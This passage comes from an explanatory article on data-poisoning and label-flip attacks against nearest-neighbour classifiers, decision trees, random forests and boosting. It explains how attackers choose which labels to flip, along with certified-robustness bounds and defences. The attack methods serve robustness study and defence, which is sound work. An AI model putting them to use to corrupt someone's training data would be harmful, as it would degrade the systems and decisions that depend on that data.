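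An attacker who knows where the clusters are can do the same damage with fewer label flips. In *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models*, Tavallali, Behzadan and colleagues (2021) attack a method related to nearest-neighbour classification. It summarises the training data as a set of labelled centres and gives each input the label of the closest one. Each centre takes the most common label in its cluster, so flipping 51 labels in a cluster of 100 changes the prediction for all 100. They prove that the number of errors on the training data can reach about twice the number of flips if the centres stay fixed. The attack starts with the smallest clusters, which need the fewest flips.

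Against an ordinary nearest-neighbour vote, the attacker's advantage depends on *k*. If the 51 flips are scattered through the cluster, the binomial sum gives an error rate in the cluster of 51% with *k* = 1 and only about 53% with *k* = 15. The attacker gets close to two errors per flip only when *k* approaches the size of the cluster. Tavallali and colleagues compared their attack with random flips and with flips near the boundary, using handwritten digits, clothing images and satellite data. They took the most accurate of several models under each attack, and their attack produced the highest or nearly the highest test error.

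In high-dimensional data, an attacker can also target hubs, training points that are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many inputs. Flipping one hub's label corrupts many votes. Drory and colleagues cite work by Tomašev and Buza, who made label errors more likely at points close to many others and found that nearest-neighbour methods resisted these errors much less well than uniform ones. The nearest-neighbour score used by Paracha and colleagues favours isolated points, which are probably the opposite of hubs. With the same number of flips, an attack on hubs might therefore do more damage than one guided by this score.

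### Guarantees from the vote margin

A vote count also limits what any attacker can do to a prediction. Suppose the winning label has *s*₁ votes among the *k* neighbours and the runner-up has *s*₂. Replacing one training point changes at most one of the *k* votes, which narrows the gap by at most two. If ties count as a success for the attacker, the prediction is safe against

$$
\left\lceil\frac{s_1-s_2}{2}\right\rceil-1
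$$

corrupted points, where the brackets mean rounding up. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, prove this for points that an attacker modifies, adds or removes, provided that a fixed rule settles ties.

With *k* = 5 in the clean ten-point example, all five neighbours of an input at 9 belong to B. The vote gap is five, so the prediction can withstand any two corrupted points. An input at 6.9 has three votes for B and two for A, so its prediction is not guaranteed to withstand even one corrupted point, and the flipped point does reverse it.

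A larger *k* allows larger gaps between vote counts, but it also lowers accuracy on clean data. A unanimous vote of 5,000 neighbours, the number Jia and colleagues used on MNIST, withstands 2,499 corrupted points. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) measured the trade-off in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, using all 60,000 MNIST training images. As *k* increased, the average number of replacements needed to change a correct prediction grew almost in proportion, while clean accuracy fell slightly. With large *k*, the classifier kept about 80% accuracy even when the attacker could replace a different set of 100 training points for each test image. Attackers who could only remove points had to change far more of them, presumably because the next-nearest neighbour, which takes the removed point's place in the vote, usually has the same label.

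A classifier's certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that it gets right with a sufficient guarantee. Jia and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour methods with ensembles in which each voter is a classifier trained on part of the data. One poisoned point can corrupt several voters in such an ensemble, but only one vote in a nearest-neighbour method. With 1,000 poisoned MNIST images, a nearest-neighbour method that counts the votes of all training points within a fixed radius had a certified accuracy 22.9% higher than an ensemble trained on random samples and 40.8% higher than one trained on separate parts of the data.

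Part of that advantage came from considering test inputs together. An attacker may be able to reverse either of two predictions but not both, because each removed training point takes a vote away from only one label. Accounting for this raised the radius method's certified accuracy by 15.1%. The argument fails for a fixed *k* because an added point can push an existing neighbour out of the vote.

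Good features matter as much as the voting rule. When Jia and colleagues measured distances between features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images rose by 43.0%. They assumed that nobody had poisoned CLIP itself.

The guarantee also assumes that the poisoned points leave all other distances unchanged. Rescaling features by their range in the poisoned data breaks this assumption, because one distant outlier can then change the neighbours of every input. The assumption holds if the scaling factors are fixed in advance or computed from trusted data.

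*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) later extended guarantees against label flips to neural networks and to voting ensembles whose members are trained on separate parts of the data. If the data is split without using the labels, each flip affects only one member's vote, as it affects only one neighbour's vote in a nearest-neighbour classifier.

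### Choosing *k* on poisoned data

The vote-margin guarantee requires a fixed *k*, but users often tune *k* on the training data. In cross-validation, they divide the data into groups, predict the labels in each group from the others, and keep the value of *k* with the fewest errors. Poisoned points can change which value is chosen. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, call this indirect influence. A distant poisoned point might raise the chosen *k* from 3 to 5 and so reverse a prediction it has no vote in.

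They call a prediction robust if it would stay the same after removing any *n* or fewer training points and retuning *k*. This definition covers poisoned points added to the data but not flipped labels, because removing a flipped point does not restore the point with its correct label.

Checking every possible removal takes too long, since even 135 Iris flowers with *n* = 3 give about 410,000 combinations. Li and colleagues therefore start with a quick test that skips the tuning. For each candidate *k*, they take the *k* + *n* nearest neighbours and remove *n* of those with the winning label. If that label still wins, and it is the same label for every candidate *k*, the prediction is certainly robust.

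If the quick test fails, the method calculates the minimum number of nearby points an attack must involve and searches only the removals that include at least that many. It repeats cross-validation only for points whose neighbours might have changed. The search ends with a proof of robustness, a specific set of points whose removal changes the answer, or a timeout.

| Dataset | *n* | Share of training data | Proved robust | Shown to be fragile |
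|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 | 2% | 86.6% | 6.7% |
| Small digit images | 16 | 1% | 80.0% | 19.0% |
| Phone motion data | 97 | 1% | 71.8% | 26.8% |
| Printed letters | 190 | 1% | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| MNIST | 180 | 0.3% | 75.0% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 0.3% | 36.0% | 64.0% |

The method left one of the 15 Iris predictions undecided, and at most 2% of the predictions on any other dataset. On CIFAR-10 it took an average of 558 seconds per input. The vote-margin test of Jia and colleagues took about one second, but it left 90% of those inputs undecided and does not account for the tuning of *k*.

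A prediction is fragile if the training data could not support it if the worst *n* points were poison, though it may still be correct. Results on the letters are poor partly because each of the 26 classes has only about 730 training examples, so 190 points make up a quarter of an average class. On MNIST, 180 points are only 3% of a class. A contamination rate that looks small for the whole dataset can still be large for the class that decides a particular vote.

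## Decision trees, random forests and boosting

A decision tree, like a nearest-neighbour classifier, bases each prediction on the training points in one region. Training uses the labels to draw these regions, so a wrong label can change both a region's shape and the prediction inside it. Combining many trees in a random forest tends to reduce a bad point's effect, while combining them through boosting can increase it.

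### Order and distance

At each step, the tree-building algorithm sorts the training points by a feature and considers a threshold between each pair of neighbouring values, usually at the midpoint. Only the order of the values determines which points fall on each side.

When the ten-point example includes the far outlier, a split at 6 puts five members of A on one side and five members of B plus the outlier on the other. The average Gini impurity of the two groups, weighted by size, is 0.15, compared with 0.45 for a split between 11 and 31. The tree therefore still splits at 6 first, then separates the outlier with a threshold at 21. It classifies all ten clean points correctly. Moving the outlier from 31 to 3,100 raises the second threshold to 1,555.5 but changes no prediction between 1 and 11.

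Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, tested this insensitivity on four datasets. They altered 10% to 35% of the features in 10% to 35% of the training points by setting values to zero, replacing them with values typical of the other class, or moving them outside their valid range. None of these changes substantially reduced a random forest's accuracy. However, the labels stayed correct, so the test did not include points like the far outlier, which also has a wrong label.

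A point close to the boundary can do more harm than a distant one. Adding a point labelled A at 6.8 moves the split from 6 to 6.9, because the tree places its threshold midway between 6.8 and 7.

### A region for one wrong label

The flipped point at 9 also leaves the first split at 6. The right-hand group then contains four members of B and one of A, so a fully grown tree keeps splitting until the point has its own region, from 8.5 to 9.5. The tree misclassifies the clean point at 9, as the nearest-neighbour method did with *k* = 1.

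If every final group, or leaf, must contain at least two training points, this region disappears. The tree can still separate 7 and 8 from the rest, but 9, 10 and 11 stay together, and B has a two-to-one majority there. A minimum of two is too small when a flipped label is at the edge of the data. If the labels at 1 and 11 are wrong, the tree can put 1 and 2 in one leaf, where the two classes tie. A minimum of three prevents this and gives ten correct answers.

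Limiting the depth (the number of successive splits) has a similar effect. The table shows how many clean points a tree classifies correctly.

| Maximum depth | Far outlier | Flipped point | 1 and 11 flipped | 1, 2, 10 and 11 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 or more | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

Shallow trees don't fit isolated flipped labels, but if an attack changes the first split, they have few others to correct it. Flipping the labels of the four farthest points moves the best first split from 6 to either 2.5 or 9.5, which are equally good. A tree of depth 1 then classifies only three points correctly, fewer than a fully grown tree.

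### How one label changes a split

A change to the first split, the root, affects the whole tree because it determines which points reach each later split. Suppose the ten points also have a second feature, equal to 0 for class A and for the point at 9, and 1 for the other four members of B. On clean data, the tree splits only once, at 6 on the original feature. Once the label at 9 becomes A, the second feature separates the training labels perfectly, while a split at 6 leaves an impurity of 0.16. The tree now uses only the second feature. If that feature gives the wrong class for one new input in ten, accuracy falls from 100% to 90%, and the errors can occur anywhere in the data. A minimum leaf size does not help, because the two leaves contain six and four points.

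Flipping one label can change a tree's root split only if another split scores almost as well. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024), in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, point out that one flip in a large dataset rarely changes the root but is more likely to change a split farther down, where fewer points determine the choice. In their example of a small node, the best split has an information gain of 0.16. Information gain is the reduction in entropy, a measure of class mixture similar to Gini impurity. A single flip changes this gain to 0.05, 0.07, 0.31 or 0.44, depending on the point's label and which side of the split it falls on.

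These four cases are enough to find every point that could change a split. The gain depends only on the number of points from each class on each side, so any two points with the same label on the same side have the same effect on it. For each node, Calzavara and colleagues calculate the gains of the current split and all the alternatives after each kind of flip. They call a point stable if flipping it would not make an alternative split the best one. When they flip a point, they follow it down the tree to the first node where it is unstable and retrain the tree only from there down.

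The size of that part differs between datasets. On Musk2 (shapes of molecules) and Spambase (word counts from emails), that part held less than half of the training data for more than 60% of points, averaged over the trees and the rounds of an attack. On a wine dataset, this was true of fewer than 30% of points, so most flips there could disturb a split near the root.

### Proofs that a prediction survives

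Instability does not mean that every prediction is fragile. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, developed a method that can prove that an attacker who added up to *n* training points could not have changed a given prediction. If *T* is the training set, the attacker must have started from one of the sets in

$$
\Delta_n(T)=\{T'\subseteq T:\ |T\setminus T'|\le n\},
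$$

which contains every set obtained by removing at most *n* points. A prediction is robust if trees trained on all these sets agree on it. As with the similar definition for nearest neighbours, this covers added points but not flipped labels.

In the clean ten-point example, removing any four points leaves the prediction for an input at 9 unchanged. Even without 7, 8, 9 and 10, the tree would split midway between 5 and 11, at 8. But removing only 7 and 8 changes the prediction for an input at 6.5, because the threshold moves to 7.

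Retraining on every possible set soon becomes impractical, so the method works with ranges of counts:

1. For each candidate split, it calculates the best and worst impurity that removing *n* points could produce.
2. It keeps every split that might be the best one for some choice of removed points.
3. It follows the chosen input through each of these splits, ignoring the branches that the input does not enter.
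4. At the end, it checks whether the lowest possible share of one class exceeds the highest possible share of every other class.

Drews and colleagues give an example with 13 points, in which a single split puts seven white points and two black ones in the same leaf as the input. Removing any two points leaves that split among the best, and the share of white in the leaf stays between 5/7 and 1, so the prediction stays white. Showing this does not require training the 92 trees that a complete check would need.

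They also tested the method on the digits 1 and 7, with 13,007 training images and 100 test images. For trees of depth 2, which were 97.6% accurate, it proved 38 of the 100 predictions robust to 64 added points, about 0.5% of the training data. Proofs took about 800 seconds on average. For one image, it proved robustness to 192 added points.

Deeper trees are harder to analyse because the number of possible paths multiplies. With purely black-and-white images and 64 added points, the average analysis time rose from 0.3 seconds at depth 1 to 933 seconds at depth 4. Merging paths made the analysis faster but less precise. At depth 3, the merged version proved 15 predictions robust in an average of 0.7 seconds each, while the version that kept paths separate proved 52 in an average of 32 seconds each. A prediction may still be robust even if the method fails to prove it.

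More depth can also make a prediction more stable. On Iris, Drews and colleagues could prove little at depth 1, because one leaf contained two species in equal numbers and removing a single flower could change the leaf's prediction. A second split separated the two species. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (2021) extended this work to forms of data bias that the user can specify.

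### Votes in a random forest

The random sample behind each tree in a forest, called a bootstrap sample, usually consists of *n* draws from the *n* training points. A given point enters it with probability

$$
1-\left(1-\frac1n\right)^n ,
$$

which is 65% for ten points and approaches 63% for large datasets. A bad point is therefore missing from more than a third of the trees, but present in the majority.

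Every fully grown tree trained on the flipped point predicts A at 9, so a majority of the trees, about 65%, give the wrong answer there. Adding trees makes the error more likely. A forest of three would misclassify the clean point at 9 about 72% of the time, and a forest of 100 almost always would. Neighbouring inputs between 8 and 8.5 are safe because only the trees trained on the point at 9 but not the one at 8 predict A there, and they make up about a quarter of the forest.

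Training each tree on a smaller sample solves the problem in this example. If each tree draws only five points, the point with the flipped label appears in 41% of the samples, and a large forest classifies all ten clean points correctly.

Forests usually do better than this example suggests, because with several features the trees can draw different regions around the same bad point. Suppose half of the trees trained on a flipped point isolate it with a narrow strip along one feature, and the other half with a strip along another. Each strip contains 10% of the new inputs, and the two features are independent. A single tree trained on the flipped point misclassifies 10% of the inputs. In the forest, an input inside only one strip gets a wrong vote from about 32% of the trees, which is too few to change the prediction. The forest misclassifies only the 1% of inputs inside both strips.

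This protection depends on the trees making different mistakes. If an attacker flips 60% of the labels in one region, a typical bootstrap sample also has about 60% wrong labels there, and the trees tend to make the same error. In the ten-point example with 1, 2, 10 and 11 flipped, a large forest of fully grown trees gets six clean points right, no more than a single tree does. Drawing five points per tree does not correct the predictions at 1 and 2, because 67% of the samples contain at least one of those two flipped points.

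### Measured losses in forests

When labels are flipped at random, forests tend to lose less than single trees. Paracha and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels in UNSW-NB15, a network-traffic dataset, and found that a tree lost 15.04 percentage points and a forest lost 8.5. The tree's loss is about what one would expect if it cut out a region for each wrong label, although the real flip rate may have been higher than 15%. They also report that using more trees reduces the effect of poisoning, but they give no accuracies for forests of different sizes.

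Farthest-point flips gave a different result in the other study by Paracha and colleagues, where the forest lost more than the tree on Iris. On the ISIC skin lesions with 25% of the labels flipped, the forest lost about 26 points, falling from 87% to 61.25%, while the tree lost 17.9. This fits the idea that averaging fails when wrong labels agree, but the evidence is weak because the test sets were small and the flipped labels differed between models.

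Anisetti and colleagues measured the effect of ensemble size more systematically, but they varied the number of forests rather than the number of trees in each. They divided the training data into as many as 21 separate parts, trained a forest on each, and took a majority vote, so a flipped label could affect only one forest. They flipped labels at random, repeated each experiment five times and tested on clean data. The table gives accuracy in per cent for one forest trained on all the data and for a vote of 21 forests.

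| Labels flipped | Musk2, one forest | Musk2, 21 forests | Android malware, one | Android malware, 21 | Spambase, one | Spambase, 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.9 | 88.2 | 98.8 | 97.1 | 94.9 | 90.1 |
| 10% | 88.4 | 89.0 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 91.7 | 90.5 |
| 20% | 84.3 | 87.5 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 88.8 | 90.9 |
| 35% | 69.5 | 81.4 | 76.3 | 96.2 | 77.5 | 90.2 |

With 35% of the labels flipped, a single random forest lost between 17 and 23 points of accuracy. A vote of 21 forests, each trained on one part of the data, lost 6.8 points on Musk2, 0.9 on the malware data and nothing on Spambase. The main drawback of voting is lower accuracy on clean data, because each forest is trained on so little of it. Each part held only about 78 molecular shapes on Musk2, compared with about 550 apps on the malware data, where the method worked best.

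A smaller ensemble can be better if the expected contamination is low. On Spambase, three forests reached 93.4% on clean data and 93.1% with 10% of the labels flipped, better than 21 forests in both cases.

### Flips chosen against a forest

Experiments with random label flips do not measure what a well-informed attacker could achieve. Trees change in jumps as the training data changes, so an attacker cannot use the gradients that guide optimised poisoning of support vector machines. Trying every combination of flips is also infeasible, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten labels out of 1,000.

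Timber, an attack by Calzavara and colleagues, flips training labels one at a time. At each step, it tries flipping each available label, retrains the affected parts of the trees, and keeps the flip that lowers accuracy most. A faster version keeps the first flip that lowers accuracy at all. The attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and its settings, and flips labels in only one class.

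The attack flipped labels equal to 10% of the training set, and was tested on forests of 2 to 15 trees with depths between 2 and 25. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both missed members of a class and false alarms. The last column gives the scores for a defence that trains 5 to 40 forests on small subsets of the poisoned data and takes a vote.

| Dataset | Clean | Timber | Faster version | Timber, with subset voting |
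|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

Subset voting fully repaired the damage only on the breast cancer data, which are so easy to classify that a tree with one split reaches an F1 score of 0.95.

Two features of the experiment probably make forests look weaker than they usually are. Calzavara and colleagues turned off bootstrap sampling, so every tree was trained on every flipped label. The flips were also more concentrated than the 10% contamination rate suggests. Only 15% of the molecular shapes in Musk2 belong to the musk class, so if the attack targeted that class in the full dataset, it relabelled about two thirds of the class. Even a crude choice of points could do a lot of harm at that rate, and a simpler attack that used no information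 about the model reduced the F1 score to 0.49.

### Boosting and the weight of a bad point

AdaBoost usually combines stumps, trees with a single split. It starts with equal weights on all training points and chooses the stump with the lowest weighted error, *r*. That stump gets a vote of

$$
v=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-r}{r}.
$$

AdaBoost then multiplies the weights of misclassified points by *e*ᵛ, divides the others by *e*ᵛ, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The misclassified points always have half of the total weight after this step.

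In the ten-point example, the first stump splits at 6 and misclassifies only the flipped point. Its error is 0.1, so the flipped point's weight triples while the others shrink to a third. That point then weighs as much as the other nine together. If the first stump misclassified only one point in a dataset of 1,000, that point would weigh as much as the other 999 together.

| Round | Flipped point's weight | Stump chosen | Weighted error | Vote |
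|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | A below 6, B above | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 50% | A below 9.5, B above | 0.11 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 28% | B below 8.5, A above | 0.22 | 0.64 |

After two rounds, the first stump still narrowly outweighs the second between 6 and 9.5, and all ten clean points are classified correctly. The third stump changes the prediction to A between 8.5 and 9.5. Together, the three stumps isolate the same region as a fully grown tree, although none of them could isolate the flipped point alone.

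The far outlier also receives half of the weight after the first round. But AdaBoost can fit this point with a threshold at 21, so it still classifies all ten clean points correctly after three rounds. Like single trees, boosted trees depend only on the order of the feature values, so the outlier's distance makes no difference.

AdaBoost's weights follow from its loss function, the sum of *e*^(−*m*) over the training points, where *m* is a point's margin and is positive when the weighted vote is correct. LogitBoost, a related method, uses the same logistic loss as logistic regression. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) explains the difference in sensitivity by how these losses grow. For a mislabelled point at *m* = −5, the exponential loss is 148 and the logistic loss is about 5. A single point's influence on later trees has no upper limit in AdaBoost but never exceeds 1 in LogitBoost.

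### Long and Servedio's theorem

In 2008, Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved that limiting a point's influence in this way does not remove the problem. Their theorem covers convex potential functions, which are smooth, convex losses that never increase as *m* rises and approach zero for large *m*. According to *The perils of being unhinged* (2021), these include the losses of AdaBoost and LogitBoost. For any such loss and any rate of random label flips between 0 and 50%, there is a dataset that a weighted vote can classify perfectly, but minimising the loss on the flipped labels gives a classifier no better than guessing.

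The construction needs only two base classifiers, *h*₁ and *h*₂, whose outputs range from −1 to 1, and a small positive number γ. Every point's true label is positive.

| Kind of point | Share of the data | Output of *h*₁ | Output of *h*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin point | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Penaliser | 1/2 | γ | −γ |
| Puller | 1/4 | γ | 5γ |

With clean labels, *h*₁ alone classifies everything correctly, and increasing its weight reduces the loss towards zero. Random flips give some copies of the large-margin point the wrong label, and the loss on those copies grows with the weight. The weight on *h*₁ therefore stays moderate, which leaves the penalisers and the puller with scores close to zero.

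The remaining way to reduce the loss is to give weight to *h*₂. Each unit of weight raises the puller's score by 5γ and lowers each penaliser's by only γ, so the loss falls even though there are twice as many penalisers. Once *h*₂ has more weight than *h*₁, the penalisers' scores become negative and the classifier misclassifies half of the data. With 10% random flips and γ = 0.05, the logistic loss is lowest when the weights are about 2.9 for *h*₁ and 3.5 for *h*₂.

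The theorem proves that a bad dataset exists for each loss and flip rate, but it does not predict how much accuracy will fall on ordinary data. Some of the later summaries collected in *What killed the Convex Booster ?* (2022) describe all methods based on convex losses as unsuited to random label noise, which is too broad. At each of the three positions in the construction, 90% of the labels are still correct, so a tree that could separate the positions would predict the right class at all of them. The failure depends on the model being limited to weighted sums of *h*₁ and *h*₂. As with probability estimates, a sufficiently flexible model can minimise the logistic loss under random flips and still predict the right class.

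### Small steps, early stopping and other losses

Gradient boosting, the most common modern form of boosting, adds small trees one at a time, each trained to predict the current model's remaining errors. With the logistic loss, the error for a point is its label, coded as 0 or 1, minus its predicted probability. Shrinkage multiplies each new tree by a learning rate below 1, so no single tree changes the model much. Early stopping ends training when accuracy on validation data stops improving.

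In the ten-point example with the flipped point, gradient boosting with stumps and no shrinkage isolates the point after three rounds, as AdaBoost does. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first seven stumps all split at 6. The eighth splits at 9.5, but the model still classifies all ten clean points correctly after that round. Given enough rounds, later stumps fit the flipped label. Shrinkage therefore delays the damage, and early stopping has to end training before it occurs.

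Early stopping can still work when some validation labels are flipped at random. With two classes and a flip rate below 50%, the flips lower measured accuracy, but the better of two models is still expected to score higher. An attacker who chooses which validation labels to flip can make the worse model score higher.

Early stopping does not always work, however. On Long and Servedio's points, a booster that stopped after choosing *h*₁ would classify everything correctly, but the 2010 version of their theorem also covers boosters that stop early. The damage a deliberate attack could do is also less clear for gradient boosting than for forests. Calzavara and colleagues could not easily extend Timber to gradient boosting and left the problem for future work, because one flipped label changes the errors that all later trees try to correct.

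Another approach is to use a non-convex loss, which can level off for points far on the wrong side, so that the booster stops trying to fit them. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) describes BrownBoost, an algorithm of this kind by Yoav Freund, and reports experiments that support the claim that it withstands random label flips. BrownBoost needs extra settings, and the paper proposes a way to tune them automatically. In *A more robust boosting algorithm*, a booster with a non-convex loss was also much more robust than AdaBoost and LogitBoost on the classification problem that Long and Servedio suggested.

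## Feature-importance scores

Users of a classifier often want to know which features its predictions depend on. A bank may have to explain why it refused a loan, and a geneticist may want to choose which genes to study. Feature-importance scores rank the features. Corrupted training data can change this ranking, whether or not it lowers accuracy.

### Four common measures

For trees, the usual score is the total impurity decrease, also called Gini importance. Each split on a feature adds to that feature's score the amount by which the split lowered the impurity, weighted by the share of training points that reached it. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) gives the formula for a forest of *T* trees:

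$$
I_j=\frac1T\sum_{\text{trees}}\;\sum_{\text{splits } s \text{ on } j}\frac{n_s}{n}\,\Delta_s .
$$

Here *n* is the number of training points, *n*ₛ is the number that reach split *s*, and Δₛ is the drop in impurity at that split. Software usually divides the scores by their total so they add up to 1. The calculation uses only the training points and their recorded labels.

Permutation importance is the drop in accuracy after shuffling one feature's values among the inputs, usually averaged over several shuffles. It needs labelled data, which can be the training set or a held-out set. *Controlled Experiments on Dark-Matter Halo Structure and Galaxy Morphology I* (2026) uses both held-out points and a forest's out-of-bag points, the training points missing from a given tree's bootstrap sample. Out-of-bag points carry training labels, some of which are wrong if the training set is poisoned.

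In a linear model, the size of a feature's weight can serve as its score if all features have a similar spread. Because the weights come from the training data alone, outliers in that data can distort the scores. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* showed that outliers can shrink a relevant feature's weight until it is hard to distinguish from the weights of irrelevant features.

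Shapley values, an idea from game theory, divide a single prediction among the features. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average prediction when the features in a set *S* keep the input's values and the others take values from other data points. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in *v* when that feature joins the set, over all the orders in which the features could join. Averaging the absolute Shapley values over many inputs gives each feature an overall score. SHAP, the best-known method of this kind, needs inputs but no labels, so flipped training labels can affect its scores only by changing the model.

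### One flipped label and an irrelevant feature

On the clean ten-point data, the tree splits once, at 6, and the only feature gets all the importance. Relabelling the point at 9 from B to A leaves six A's and four B's, with an impurity of 0.48. The split at 6 now lowers the impurity by 0.32. The other 0.16 remains in the right-hand group, which contains one A and four B's.

Suppose the data also have a second feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1 and unrelated to the class. By chance, the flipped point at 9 has the value 0.9, the point at 10 has 0.7, and the rest have lower values. One split at 0.8 on this feature isolates the flipped point, whereas the first feature would need two splits. The second feature therefore gets the remaining 0.16, a third of the total importance, although it predicts nothing.

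Such coincidences are common. A random continuous feature can isolate one particular point out of five whenever that point has the highest or lowest value, which happens 40% of the time. With ten such features, the chance that at least one can isolate the point is 99%. A random yes-or-no feature can do so only 6% of the time. Impurity scores are known to favour features with many possible splits, a finding that *TRIP* (2025) credits to *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl et al., 2007). Flipped labels give this bias more opportunities to affect the scores.

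The four rows below show feature-importance scores for the same poisoned tree. The Shapley values count a prediction of B as 1 and a prediction of A as 0. Half of the new inputs belong to each class.

| Measure | Data | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity decrease | Training points, one label flipped | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Permutation, drop in accuracy | Training points, one label flipped | 45 points | 13 points |
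| Permutation, drop in accuracy | Clean new inputs | 40 points | 0 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | New inputs, no labels | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The tree predicts A for any input above 6 whose second feature exceeds 0.8, so it misclassifies 10% of new inputs. Shuffling the second feature changes which inputs it gets wrong but not how many on average, so the permutation score on clean data is zero. On the training points, shuffling lowers accuracy because the tree no longer fits the flipped label. The Shapley score correctly reflects that the tree's predictions depend on the second feature, whereas permutation on clean held-out data measures how much a feature helps the model predict correctly.

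A random-noise feature is a useful baseline for importance scores. *Machine Learning to Predict Spectral Anisotropy in Valence-to-Core X-ray Emission Spectroscopy* (2026) divided each feature's permutation score by that of a noise feature, so a result of 1 meant the feature was no more important than noise. Someone who suspects poisoning could add a noise feature to the training data and check whether it has a large impurity score but a permutation score near zero on clean data.

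### Random flips and the total importance

Random flips need not change the ranking in a large dataset. With two classes, if a share *p* of the points in a node belongs to B, the Gini impurity is 2*p*(1 − *p*). A split that sends shares *w*₁ and *w*₂ of these points to groups with B shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ lowers the impurity by

$$
2\left[w_1(p_1-p)^2+w_2(p_2-p)^2\right].
$$

Random label flips at rate ε multiply every difference between class shares by 1 − 2ε, so they multiply the impurity decrease by (1 − 2ε)². This factor is the same for every split, so it cancels when the software divides the scores by their total.

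Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, measured this with 1,000 artificial points whose class depended only on the first of two features. They limited trees to a depth of 2. These are the results for uncorrelated features:

| Labels inverted | Tree accuracy | Tree importance | Forest accuracy | Forest importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84, 0.16 |
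| 25% | 0.72 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.77, 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.39, 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.55, 0.45 |

With 25% of the labels inverted, the tree's importance scores did not change, although its accuracy seemed to fall by 28 points. But the test labels were inverted at the same rate, so even a perfect classifier would score about 75% against them, and the tree had probably lost little real accuracy. With 50% inverted, the labels contain no information about the class and the importance scores are arbitrary. In a similar run with slightly correlated features, the irrelevant feature got all the importance.

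Without the depth limit, the scores would have changed. If one split separates two equally common classes, randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels reduces that split's share of the total importance to (1 − 2ε)². The remaining 4ε(1 − ε) goes to splits that fit flipped labels. This remainder is 19% when 5% of the labels are wrong, 36% at 10% and 51% at 15%. The relevant feature gets some of it back, but if there are many irrelevant features, they will probably get most of it.

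Attacks can also reduce accuracy without changing the importance scores, because the scores depend on how much a model uses a feature, not on whether it uses the feature correctly. With the labels at 1, 2, 10 and 11 flipped, a fully grown tree on the original ten-point feature splits at 2.5, 6 and 9.5. The feature still has 100% of the importance, but the tree misclassifies four of the ten clean points.

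### Scores under farthest-point flips

Paracha and colleagues reported importance scores for three features in each of their datasets. Each cell below follows one feature from clean data to 10% and then 15% flipped labels:

| Model and dataset | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, Iris | 0.90, 0.87, 0.79 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.07 | 0.02, 0.11, 0.12 |
| Forest, Iris | 0.66, 0.58, 0.52 | 0.15, 0.19, 0.22 | 0.17, 0.22, 0.25 |
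| Support vector machine, Iris | 0.90, 0.78, 0.86 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.08, 0.15, 0.02 |
| Tree, MNIST | 0.39, 0.39, 0.39 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.32 | 0.26, 0.27, 0.28 |
| Forest, MNIST | 0.39, 0.39, 0.39 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.32 | 0.26, 0.27, 0.27 |
| Support vector machine, MNIST | 0.40, 0.34, 0.36 | 0.16, 0.23, 0.21 | 0.43, 0.42, 0.42 |
| Tree, ISIC | 0.36, 0.28, 0.32 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.37 | 0.35, 0.32, 0.30 |
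| Forest, ISIC | 0.31, 0.31, 0.34 | 0.35, 0.36, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.32, 0.32 |
| Support vector machine, ISIC | 0.33, 0.30, 0.32 | 0.27, 0.22, 0.33 | 0.39, 0.47, 0.33 |

On Iris, the top feature's score falls in both the tree and the forest as more labels are flipped, and the forest's three scores become more equal. One would expect this if the later splits were fitting flipped labels. Paracha and colleagues nevertheless describe the impact on importance scores as minimal for all three models.

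The clearest change of rank is in the decision tree trained on ISIC, where the second feature moves from last place to first. Paracha and colleagues report this change at 15% label flips, but their figures already show it at 10%. The feature it displaced had led by only 0.01 on clean data. The random forest's top feature on ISIC also changes, again by a margin of 0.01. They report that the support vector machine's feature ranks did not change on Iris, but its second and third features swapped places.

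The MNIST scores barely change, although the tree loses 15 points of accuracy when 25% of the labels are flipped. The scores may not come from the same models as the accuracy figures. The three features account for 99% of the total importance, yet each image has 784 pixels, and no three pixels can reliably distinguish ten digits. Perhaps the researchers trained the models behind the scores on a compressed version of the images, or rescaled the scores of three chosen pixels to add up to 1.

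### Variation between seeds

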